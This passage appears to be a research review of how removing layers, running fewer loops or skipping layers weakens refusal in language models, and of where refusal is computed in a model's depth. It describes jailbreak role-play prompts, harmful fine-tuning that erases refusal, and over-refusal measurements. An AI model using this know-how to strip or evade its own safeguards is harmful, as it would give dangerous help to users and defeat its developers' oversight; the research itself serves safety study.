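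Azizi and colleagues tested the same Qwen model with layers removed, as a control for an experiment on a different kind of network. They used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and applied their coherence filter. They ran the same test on Qwen3-1.7B, another ordinary model with 28 layers. In the table below, the refusal and compliance columns cover only coherent answers, while the mathematics column covers all 120 GSM8K problems.

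| Model | Layers removed | Coherent answers to harmful prompts | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 100% | 0.985 | 0.445 | 0.540 | 0.004 | 0.667 |
| | 1 | 72% | 0.979 | 0.542 | 0.437 | 0.005 | 0.342 |
| | 2 | 44% | 0.965 | 0.571 | 0.394 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| | 4 | 35% | 0.978 | 0.625 | 0.353 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
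| | 6 | 23% | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.115 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 100% | 0.803 | 0.053 | 0.750 | 0.089 | 0.733 |
| | 1 | 98% | 0.784 | 0.053 | 0.731 | 0.098 | 0.633 |
| | 2 | 35% | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.670 | 0.143 | 0.458 |
| | 4 | 14% | 0.568 | 0.125 | 0.443 | 0.270 | 0.058 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal gap shrinks as it loses layers because over-refusal rises. Among its coherent answers, it still refused nearly every harmful prompt, and harmful compliance was no higher than 0.008 even before filtering. This suggests that many of the refusals Dhoka and colleagues found missing from the same model had become broken text that matched none of the 27 phrases. The comparison is loose, since the two groups used different prompts and may have removed different layers. Still, a refusal rate of 29% to 51% can't safely be read as a compliance rate of 49% to 71%.

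Qwen3-1.7B is more worrying. Its harmful compliance rose from 0.089 to 0.143 with two layers removed and to 0.270 with four. However, the 0.270 figure is based on 37 answers, and the unfiltered rate with four layers removed was 0.100, barely above the original 0.088.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that an ordinary model loses refusal last as layers are removed. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap and 63% of its mathematics accuracy, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. With one layer removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 81% of its refusal gap and 51% of its mathematics accuracy. But the comparison favours refusal, because the filter discards incoherent answers from the safety test but not from the mathematics test.

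Multiplying the refusal rate by the coherent share gives the share of all harmful prompts that received a coherent refusal. With two layers removed, this stricter measure falls from 0.985 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model keeps 43% of its coherent refusals but only 21% of its accuracy in mathematics, so refusal still declines less than accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same cut lowers the measure from 0.80 to 0.23, and accuracy declines less, with the model keeping 63% of it and 29% of its coherent refusals. The measure is a lower bound on refusal, because it excludes replies that decline and then repeat themselves until they run out of space, even though these give no help. Which ability declines less in Qwen3-1.7B therefore depends on how incoherent replies are counted.

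Heavier cuts to Qwen3-1.7B, made a quarter of the layers at a time, produced a model that seemed to refuse almost everything. With a quarter of the layers removed, it solved under 1% of the mathematics problems and refused 97% of harmful prompts and 56% of harmless ones, though the 56% is based on only 18 coherent answers. With three-quarters removed, the recorded refusal rates were 95% for harmful prompts and 99% for harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues nonetheless describe this last model as neither refusing nor helping, so their labelling evidently counts some non-answers as refusals. About 82% of its answers to harmful prompts passed the coherence filter. The over-refusal recorded after heavy cuts, including the rate of 0.885 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, may therefore be partly an artefact of the labelling.

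### Running fewer loops

The main experiment by Azizi and colleagues reached the opposite result on recurrent-depth models. These networks apply one block of layers several times in a row, feeding its output back in as input. If $x$ is the original input and $h_k$ is the internal state after $k$ repetitions, or loops, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x),$$

with the same weights in $f$ each time. The operator chooses the number of loops when the model runs, and fewer loops are cheaper. The Ouro models, released with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, repeat their whole stack and were trained with four loops. The versions called Thinking had extra training in reasoning.

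| Model | Loops | Coherent answers to harmful prompts | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 92% | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| | 2 | 88% | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| | 1 | 59% | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 |
| | 2 | 99% | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 |
| | 1 | 38% | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 |
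| | 2 | 100% | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 |
| | 1 | 96% | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 |

At half depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy in mathematics and 78% of its refusal gap. Its harmful compliance rose from 0.038 to 0.205, or from about 10 of 260 prompts to about 53 of 258. Almost all of its answers were coherent, so broken text can't explain the change. An operator who checked only a mathematics benchmark would see a modest drop in accuracy and miss the fivefold increase in harmful compliance.

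The larger model barely changed at half depth. At one loop, it complied at almost ten times its original rate and 96% of its answers were still coherent, but it had lost about a third of its accuracy.

The evidence that refusal falls faster than ability is less certain than these cases suggest. For three models, Azizi and colleagues subtracted the share of accuracy kept at one loop from the share of the refusal gap kept, so a negative difference means that refusal fell more. The difference was statistically clear only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, at −0.237 (95% interval −0.430 to −0.046). It was −0.194 for Ouro-1.4B and −0.090 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and both intervals include zero.

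Several checks supported the rise in compliance itself. A larger judge model gave lower rates but the same pattern, with Ouro-1.4B-Thinking rising from 0.027 at four loops to 0.163 at two. The researchers also ran a test that needed no generated text and therefore no judge, comparing the probability the model gave to a sentence agreeing to the request with the probability it gave to a refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the agreeing sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop. For harmless prompts, the figure rose only from 76% to 78%. The same test found no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so the evidence for that model depends on its written answers.

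Lower depth also added to the effect of jailbreak prompts. At full depth, asking Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to write as a character without morals raised its compliance on 100 harmful requests from 0.080 to 0.717. With one loop, its compliance was 0.447 without the jailbreak and 0.830 with it.

The shallow models still represented whether a request was harmful, but they failed to turn that information into a refusal. Azizi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal state after each loop to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four.

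A second recurrent-depth model, Huginn-0125, has a different design and normally runs for about 32 loops. The released version rarely refused, so the researchers first gave it ordinary safety training. After that training, its harmful compliance was 0.031 at 32 loops and 0.194 at four. Training at randomly chosen depths largely removed this difference.

### Why deleted layers may behave differently

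Running Ouro with fewer loops skips computation but removes no weights, because every loop passes through the entire stack. The step that converts the state into token probabilities also always follows the same final layer. Ouro models have a built-in mechanism for stopping early, so they can answer after one or two loops by design. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so deleting a layer removes whatever those weights did and also changes the input to the layers above.

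Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave coherent answers to 99% of harmful prompts after losing half of its computation, while Qwen3-1.7B did so for 35% after losing two of its 28 layers. A small pruned model may therefore become unable to write a useful answer before its refusals weaken enough for anyone to exploit.

The models' internal states also differ. Azizi and colleagues computed a refusal direction at several depths and compared each with the direction at full depth. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the cosine similarity was 0.486 after one of four loops and 0.910 after two. In Qwen3-1.7B, it was 0.042 after a quarter of the layers and 0.115 after half. The looped model's refusal direction approaches its final form early and gradually, while the ordinary model's is still nearly perpendicular to its final direction at half depth.

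Azizi and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal in looped models to safety training at a single depth, which does not prepare the model to refuse at other depths. The same explanation applies to pruned models, since nobody trains a model to refuse with particular layers missing. Losing fluency as well seems to keep the small ordinary models from becoming dangerous.

That protection may be weaker in larger models. Llama-2-13B stayed largely capable without a quarter of its layers, so a model like it could still give competent help with harmful requests if it no longer refused them.

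### Models of 7 billion parameters and more

Safety tests of depth-pruned models at this scale are rare, but *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) includes one as a baseline for its own method. Li and Harris pruned Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32 layers to 24 with ShortGPT, which uses block influence to choose layers, and made another 24-layer version with LaCo, which merges layers instead of deleting them. The unpruned model gave unsafe responses to 8.33% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak requests. Their own safety-trained model gave unsafe responses to 30.21%, which they report was the lowest rate among all the compressed and layer-skipping versions of Llama they tested. The ShortGPT and LaCo models must therefore have exceeded 30.21%, more than three and a half times the unpruned model's rate.

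This is the best available evidence that depth pruning makes a larger chat model less safe, but the test may have been small. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/96, which suggests 96 prompts or some multiple of that. The responses were also labelled by an automatic judge, WildGuard, and such a judge can mislabel rambling, on-topic text as harmful help. That is a real risk here because a similar cut sharply raised the perplexity of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

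Li and Harris mainly studied layer skipping, in which a small trained network decides which layers to run for each token. FlexiDepth skips whole layers in the upper half of the model, while DiffSkip skips only the MLPs. On the same WildJailbreak prompts, FlexiDepth had an unsafe-response rate of 41.67% and DiffSkip 31.25%. FlexiDepth still answered 65.66% of GSM8K problems correctly, so it was still a working model. Compared with the full model, its false refusals fell from 21.88% to 5.47% on harmless WildJailbreak prompts but rose from 4.4% to 12.0% on the harmless prompts in XSTest, so it wasn't simply readier to answer everything.

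Skipping is more like pruning than looping is, because each layer has its own weights. But the skipped layers remain available for other tokens, and these models are trained to handle skipping. FlexiDepth may therefore stay fluent where a pruned model would not, which would make it more able to give harmful help. Li and Harris also found that restoring skipped layers one at a time sometimes raised the unsafe-response rate, so the loss of safety depends on which layers are missing as well as how many.

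Other work at this scale prunes within layers. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B with 30% of their structures pruned, selected separately for each input. Exempting structures associated with alignment raised refusal rates on WildJailbreak by up to 50% for the same amount of computation, so some of the refusals lost without the exemption were lost because of which structures were pruned rather than how much was pruned.

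In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pruned individual weights in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They left out structured pruning, which includes deleting layers, because it often damages models badly without retraining. They measured ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but not refusal. Most scores fell, but under the harshest setting of one method, Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score doubled from 36% to 72%, while its ethics score fell from 81% to 60% and its robustness score from 72% to 47%. The higher fairness score more likely reflects a loss of competence than a real improvement, similar to the toxicity scores that Xu and colleagues found for unreadable text.

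Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* that weight pruning also sharply reduced genuine refusals in models that take images as well as text. They paired harmful inputs with closely matched harmless ones, which makes it easier to determine whether a model has become less willing to refuse in general or less able to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

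In contrast, *Pruning for Protection* (2024) reports that lightly pruning the weights of 7-billion-parameter chat models made them more resistant to jailbreaks, without any fine-tuning. The experiment set 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights to zero in Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, and the benefit was greatest when it pruned only the attention weights. Its scoring reduces one of the confounds above by counting incomplete answers to harmful requests as successful jailbreaks, along with correct ones, so a model could not appear safe just by answering badly. The protective effect may not carry over to layer removal, which deletes a layer's attention and MLP together, whereas attention-only pruning zeroed at most 30% of the attention weights and left every MLP unchanged.

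## Where refusal is computed in the depth of a model

All four small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned refused fewer harmful prompts afterwards. Pruning by block influence may have removed the layers that refusal depends on, or it may have damaged all the models' abilities alike. To tell which, we need to know where in the stack a model computes refusal. Researchers have investigated this by removing layers, scaling their weights, and copying weights or internal states from one model to another. Their answers range from near the bottom of the stack to about four-fifths of the way up, partly because the methods test different things.

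### Removing or weakening layers

The test most similar to depth pruning is to delete layers and check for harmful answers. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a model a harmful prompt and removed one or more consecutive layers, up to half the total, until it answered harmfully. They repeated this over sets of 100 and 200 harmful prompts and counted how often each layer was part of a successful removal. The counts were highest for layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers. Almost none of the later layers seemed to be involved in refusal.

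A harmful answer after layers are removed shows that the model needed something in those layers to refuse. Those layers may not compute refusal themselves, because deleting an early layer also changes the input to every layer above it. Kim and colleagues found that early layers matter for nearly everything. The counting is also imprecise, because when removing a run of several layers produces a harmful answer, every layer in the run is counted.

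Scaling a layer's weights disturbs the model much less. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, multiplied the attention and MLP weights of one layer by $1+\alpha$ and then by $1-\alpha$, and counted the model's refusals each time. If $c_l^{+}(\alpha)$ and $c_l^{-}(\alpha)$ are the two counts for layer $l$, the layer's sensitivity is

$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

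A high value means strengthening the layer increases refusals and weakening it reduces them. Layer 13 scored highest in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 18 of 28 scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B. When $\alpha$ was above 0.2, many layers behaved erratically, so the method only works for small changes.

Li and colleagues checked the result for Llama 3 in a second way. They ranked the examples in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, by how much more their internal representations resembled harmful compliance than refusal, and fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 highest-ranked. They repeated this using the representations from each layer from 11 to 31. The layer 13 ranking produced the highest attack success rate.

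The search excluded layers before layer 11, on the grounds that they carry no information about safety, so it could not have found the layers that Zhao and colleagues identified. It also used harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse by mistake. A model is almost as likely to answer such prompts as to refuse them, so the score identifies the layer that most easily changes the response to a borderline prompt. A model might need different layers to refuse a plain request for help with a crime.

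### Restoring refusal in a model that lacks it

Other experiments test what is enough to make a non-refusing model refuse. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) created hybrids by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen (28 layers) and the other on Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, so a hybrid's refusal rate could range from 0% to 100%.

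In the Qwen pair, copying every MLP made the hybrid refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. Copying the MLPs also had the larger effect in both pairs in tests on three sets of 30 prompts. Some of this difference probably comes from size, since MLPs hold more than four-fifths of the weights in each layer of these models. Copying the MLPs also carried over mistaken refusals. The MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts from a set chosen to expose over-refusal, and the attention hybrid refused 2.

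Zong and colleagues then copied MLPs in blocks of four layers, adding at each step the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each model pair and prompt set, but the refusal counts support this ranking less strongly than its consistency suggests. In the Llama pair, the block on its own produced two, zero and one refusals out of 30. On the set where it produced none, no other block produced any either, so it ranked first on a tie-break that compared other kinds of safe answer. In the Qwen pair, on the 100-prompt set, the same block produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 produced 11, while copying all the MLPs together produced 61.

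The more important half of the stack even differs between the two pairs. When the researchers copied both attention and MLP weights, the lower half of the Qwen model produced 24 refusals out of 100 and the upper half produced 44. In the Llama pair, the lower half produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three sets of 30, and the upper half produced 0, 2 and 0.

The blocks' effects are not additive. The Qwen hybrid refused 64 of the 100 prompts with six of its seven MLP blocks copied, and 61 with all seven. On one of the smaller sets, copying the seventh block cut refusals from 24 to 19 out of 30. In five of the six original searches, copying more safety-trained weights reduced refusals at one or more steps. Samples of 30 are noisy, but if layers interact like this, removing one layer alone does not show what removing it would do as part of a larger cut. Song and colleagues found the same problem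 with perplexity when they deleted neighbouring layers from OPT-6.7B.

Activation patching copies internal states instead of weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, first destroyed refusal in six chat models by fine-tuning each on up to 100 harmful examples. They then ran the original and the damaged model side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, they overwrote the damaged model's residual stream with the original's, at every token of the prompt and the reply. Let $R(\ell)$ be the refusal rate after patching at layer $\ell$, and $R_{\max}$ the rate after patching at the last layer. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer at which the patch restores at least half of the possible refusals:

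$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\max}\}.$$

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved deeper into the model. In one group of training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a patch at layer 12 restored the refusal rate to at most 5%, and a patch at layer 15 restored it to 77% to 91%, compared with 92% to 96% in the intact model. Across the six models, the transition occurred between about half and four-fifths of the way through the layers.

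A successful patch shows that, by that depth, the original model has computed enough for the layers above to produce a refusal, even after harmful training has altered those layers. But the residual stream carries the output of every layer below, so the patch cannot show which of those layers did this computation. The depth of the transition also depends on how much harmful training the model received. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition was on average at 38% of the model's depth after training on five harmful examples, and at 53% after 100. In all six models, it was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that destroyed refusal.

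### A depth that moves

Refusal does not seem to depend on a fixed set of layers up to the transition, because protecting those layers does not preserve it. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, so that training could not change them, and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell to 1% or less, and the transition moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The transition stayed at layer 15 when they froze only layers 0 to 5, and moved to layer 29 or 30 when they froze layers 0 to 23. The other five models also lost refusal with their lower layers frozen, and their transitions then lay two to nine layers above the frozen part.

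Training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models. Training only the top four destroyed it in five of them, but OLMo-2-13B kept a refusal rate of 57% to 69%. A model can therefore lose refusal through changes to layers near either end.

The refusal rates overstate how harmful the partly frozen models became. Across the six models, the share of replies that a safety classifier rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these replies repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical.

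This experiment is limited evidence about pruning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples favours any change that makes the model comply, whereas block influence scores layers without regard to refusal. A layer that training can exploit isn't necessarily one whose deletion would do harm. Position did matter when there was less fine-tuning. After training on only five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B kept a refusal rate of 91% to 96% when Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17, but 16% to 24% when they froze the same number of layers at the top.

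### Localised or distributed refusal

The strongest evidence against refusal depending on a small set of components comes from LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that takes images as well as text. Elluru and colleagues used activation patching to rank 81 components of the model: the attention and the MLP in each of its 40 language layers, and the projector that feeds image information into those layers. The projector ranked first, followed by attention in layers 13 to 16 and the MLPs in layers 17 and 19. They then set half of the weights in the top 30 components to zero. Genuine refusals, which exclude incoherent replies, fell from 39.0% to 32.5% of harmful inputs. Pruning random sets of 30 components in the same way reduced them to 32.6% on average. Pruning only the projector reduced them to 35.8%, even though it had ranked first.

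If those 30 components were specially necessary for refusal, pruning them should have done more harm than pruning 30 chosen at random from the 81. The near-equal results are weaker evidence against this than they look. The pruning method removes the weights that matter least to a component's output, and it left half of every component in place. The unpruned model refused only 39% of harmful inputs, which leaves little room for a difference to show. A random choice would also include about 11 of the top 30 components on average. Deleting the components outright, as depth pruning does, might have shown a clearer difference. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model is neither fully localised nor fully diffuse.

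Lee and colleagues tested a defence called SPPFT, which freezes bands of "safety layers" identified in earlier work, such as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal was at most 19% in the four models with published bands. Freezing an equally wide band higher in the model preserved about as much refusal.

Models may also differ in how compactly they represent refusal. In OLMo-2-13B, Lee and colleagues replaced the full patch with its component along a single direction and still recovered 89% to 100% of the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same replacement recovered 0% to 39%. These figures come from a handful of runs, but they suggest that the claim that refusal lies along a single direction fits some models much better than others. The experiments support the view that refusal favours certain depths, since position mattered under light fine-tuning, but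 not the view that a few layers hold refusal by themselves.

### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

Some of the disagreement about depth may arise because recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps. Harmful fine-tuning can break refusal while leaving recognition largely intact. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on each original model to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied the same probe to its fine-tuned version. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's area under the ROC curve was still between 0.89 and 0.997, although the model had stopped refusing. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.83 to 0.85 on the same prompts.

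Most of this ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining. Probes trained inside three base models scored 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 in the chat versions. The shallowest probe, at layer 9 of 32 in the Llama models, already separated the prompts well. A probe that works at an early layer is therefore weak evidence of where safety training put refusal.

Information about whether a prompt is harmful can survive in a form that the rest of the model no longer uses correctly. In 49 of 72 tests, harmful training shifted the probe's scores so far that its original cut-off between harmful and harmless classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. Resetting the cut-off using only harmless prompts recovered some of the accuracy, but not in every case. Later layers might fail in a similar way if they respond only when the harmfulness signal reaches a certain strength.

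The refusal itself forms in later layers. Elluru and colleagues converted LLaVA's residual stream into token probabilities at each layer, as if that layer were the last. On harmful inputs, the combined probability of refusal words rose from 0.05% at layer 12 to 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37. On harmless inputs, it stayed below 2.5% throughout.

Lee and colleagues examined four intact models and found that in two of them, layers above the transition depth still added to the refusal direction. Erasing the direction at the final layer alone was enough to stop refusals. Pruning a late layer could therefore weaken refusal while leaving the recognition of harm intact. The looped models that Azizi and colleagues ran at reduced depth failed in this way. Finding out whether pruned models do too would require probing a pruned model and testing its refusals on the same prompts, but Dhoka and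 colleagues scored only the written replies.

### Refusal depths and block-influence cuts

Models have different numbers of layers, so the table below also gives each location as a fraction of depth, which is the layer's number (counting from 0) divided by the total number of layers. The transition depths are averages over three runs with 100 harmful examples each.

| Model | Method | Study | Layers | Fraction of depth |
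|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Removing layers | Zhao and colleagues | 2–6 of 32 | 0.06–0.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | Removing layers | Zhao and colleagues | 4–6 of 32 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transplanting MLPs | Zong and colleagues | 8–11 of 32 | 0.25–0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Transplanting MLPs | Zong and colleagues | 8–11 of 28 | 0.29–0.39 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Patching components | Elluru and colleagues | 13–17 and 19 of 40 | 0.33–0.48 |
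| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Scaling weights | Li and colleagues | 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
| Tulu-3-8B (built on Llama-3.1) | Patching the stream | Lee and colleagues | 15 of 32 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Patching the stream | Lee and colleagues | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patching the stream | Lee and colleagues | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Patching the stream | Lee and colleagues | 21 of 40 | 0.53 |
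| Qwen2.5-7B | Scaling weights | Li and colleagues | 18 of 28 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Patching the stream | Lee and colleagues | 31 of 48 | 0.65 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Patching the stream | Lee and colleagues | 39 of 48 | 0.81 |

Most of these locations lie in the lower two-thirds of the stack. Pruning by block influence usually removes higher layers. In Llama-2-7B, it removed layers 21 to 29, at fractional depths 0.66 to 0.91, far above layers 4 to 6. Dhoka and colleagues' cuts are more scattered, and the next table lists them alongside the depths found in larger models of the same family.

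| Pruned model | Layers removed | Fraction of depth | Refusal depths in the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12–13 of 16 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.25–0.53 (Llama 3 and 3.1) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16 and 24–26 of 28 | 0.46–0.57 and 0.86–0.93 | 0.29–0.39 and 0.64–0.65 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6 and 20–22 of 24 | 0.25 and 0.83–0.92 | none found |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8 and 13 of 16 | 0.50 and 0.81 | 0.50–0.53 |

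The clearest overlap is in OLMo-2-1B, which lost a layer at the same relative depth as the transition in OLMo-2-7B. The lower cut in Qwen2.5-1.5B is between the depths found in other Qwen models, but it matches those for Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2. Layer 6 of SmolLM2 is level with the bottom of the block that Zong and colleagues favoured in Llama. The cut in Llama-3.2-1B is well above every location found in the Llama 3 family.

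Overlap between the removed layers and the depths where refusal was located does not predict the damage here. OLMo-2-1B had the closest overlap and Llama-3.2-1B had none, yet OLMo-2-1B kept more of its refusal gap after each model lost two layers. A comparison of two models from different families is not conclusive, since one may be less affected by losing any layer. But if the located depths were decisive, OLMo-2-1B would more likely have kept less of its gap than Llama-3.2-1B.

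The depth fractions are also uncertain. They come from models several times larger, and refusal may sit at a different relative depth in a small model. Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B alone gave three different depths, depending on whether researchers transplanted weights, scaled them or patched the residual stream.

Even an exact match would not show that a cut caused the loss by removing refusal in particular. The same cuts nearly wiped out function calling and mathematics in all four models, so refusals could have declined as part of the general damage. A fair test would delete the same number of layers from different depths of one model, with cuts that harm its general ability about equally, and compare the refusal gaps. Lee and colleagues used a control of this kind by freezing equal numbers of layers at opposite ends of the stack, and Elluru and colleagues did so by pruning random components.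 Dhoka and colleagues made one main cut per model, chosen by block influence, so their results cannot separate the effect of the layers' position from the effect of losing layers at all.

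## How calibration data changes the choice of layers

Adding refusal data to an importance score can protect refusal only if it changes which layers are selected for pruning. Whether it can do so depends on what makes a layer redundant. On the structural view, redundancy is a fixed property of the trained model, so different scores and texts should all lead to the same layers. On the functional view, a layer is redundant only relative to some data and some measure of damage, so a layer that is redundant for predicting web text might be essential for solving equations or declining a request.

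Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, name these two views and test them. They treat pruning as a choice among sets of layers. If a model has to lose $M$ layers, the best set is

$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|=M} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}; f_{-S}),$$

where $f_{-S}$ is the model without the layers in $S$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the calibration data, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective, which measures how badly the model does on that data. The structural view predicts that $S^*$ stays the same when $\mathcal{D}$ or $\mathcal{L}$ changes.

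### Two objectives, three models

Kim, Yun and colleagues removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without healing. In one configuration, they chose layers whose removal kept perplexity on C4 low. In the other, they used commonsense questions and a task likelihood margin, which measures how much more likely correct answers are than wrong ones under the model. Each configuration used 64 calibration samples. They ran the same seven search algorithms in both. These ranged from one-shot removal, which ranks the layers once and deletes the lowest, to genetic and Bayesian searches over whole sets of layers.

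The configuration using C4 perplexity mostly selected neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the stack, while the one using the margin selected more scattered layers. The table shows the effect of one-shot removal on perplexity, averaged over three text collections, and on accuracy, averaged over six commonsense tests.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity, chosen by C4 | Perplexity, chosen by margin | Accuracy, chosen by C4 | Accuracy, chosen by margin |
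|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 10.18 | 10.18 | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| | 7 | 19.35 | 40.78 | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| | 9 | 28.46 | 138.97 | 54.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 10.27 | 10.27 | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| | 7 | 21.02 | 166.25 | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| | 9 | 28.19 | over 1,000 | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 15.64 | 15.64 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| | 7 | 25.42 | 7,164.9 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| | 9 | 32.42 | 54,071 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

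Choosing layers by the margin always made the model worse at predicting text. After losing seven layers, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 40.78 instead of 19.35, though its accuracy was 2.5 points higher. In three of the six pruned settings, the margin also gave lower accuracy, even though its calibration questions were the same kind as the test questions. Calibrating on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the pruned model stays good at it, and the same could be true of refusal. Removing all the layers at once may be part of the problem. When the researchers removed layers greedily, one at a time, Qwen3-8B kept 60.1% accuracy after losing nine layers chosen by the margin and 54.4% after losing nine chosen by C4 perplexity.

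Changing the search algorithm usually altered perplexity by less than a factor of ten, while changing the configuration altered it by a factor of more than 1,000 in the worst case. The two had about the same effect on accuracy, which shifted by up to 5.8 points with a different configuration and up to 7.5 with a different algorithm. Longer searches improved accuracy only slightly. On Llama-3-8B, with seven layers chosen by the margin, one-shot removal took nine minutes and kept 58.0% accuracy, a Bayesian search took 71 minutes and kept 60.9%, and beam search took almost four hours and kept 60.1%.

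The algorithms also chose different layers from one another. Under C4 perplexity, the average overlap between two algorithms' choices (the number of layers both chose, divided by the number either chose) was 0.63 for the Llama models but 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. No layer of Qwen3-8B appeared in all seven choices. Kim, Yun and colleagues do not give a matching figure for the overlap between the two configurations, so it is hard to tell how much more the choices differed between configurations than between algorithms.

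The larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they changed the data and the objective together. The results support the functional view when both change, but they do not show that new data alone, such as harmful prompts added to an existing score, would alter which layers are cut. The results also come from a single random seed.

### Changing only the data

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) computed the same score, block influence, on books (PG19) and on two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH500 and AIME24). Their models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning. The table lists the first seven layers that would be deleted under each ranking, in order.

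| Model | Books | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25, 27, 26, 24, 28, 23, 22 | 25, 24, 26, 23, 27, 28, 22 | 25, 23, 24, 26, 27, 22, 28 |
| s1.1-7B | 16, 17, 15, 14, 18, 13, 12 | 2, 16, 15, 5, 17, 14, 13 | 16, 2, 15, 17, 14, 5, 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20, 17, 21, 18, 2, 16, 19 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 17, 4, 20 | 2, 3, 1, 20, 17, 5, 16 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer ranking varies with the calibration text, but a seven-layer cut removes layers 22 to 28 in every case. In s1.1-7B, calibrating on the mathematics problems replaces two of the seven layers with layers 2 and 5. The choice changes most in Qwen3-8B, where the seven layers selected using Books and the seven selected using MATH500 have only three in common, and three-layer cuts would have none in common.

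Wang and colleagues conclude that calibration data matters most for specialised models. But both models they found sensitive to it come from the Qwen family, and Gromov and colleagues had already found unusual patches of high similarity in the early layers of older Qwen models. The sensitivity may come from the model family rather than the reasoning training. The comparison covers only the layer rankings, so it doesn't show whether cuts based on mathematics data preserve mathematical ability better.

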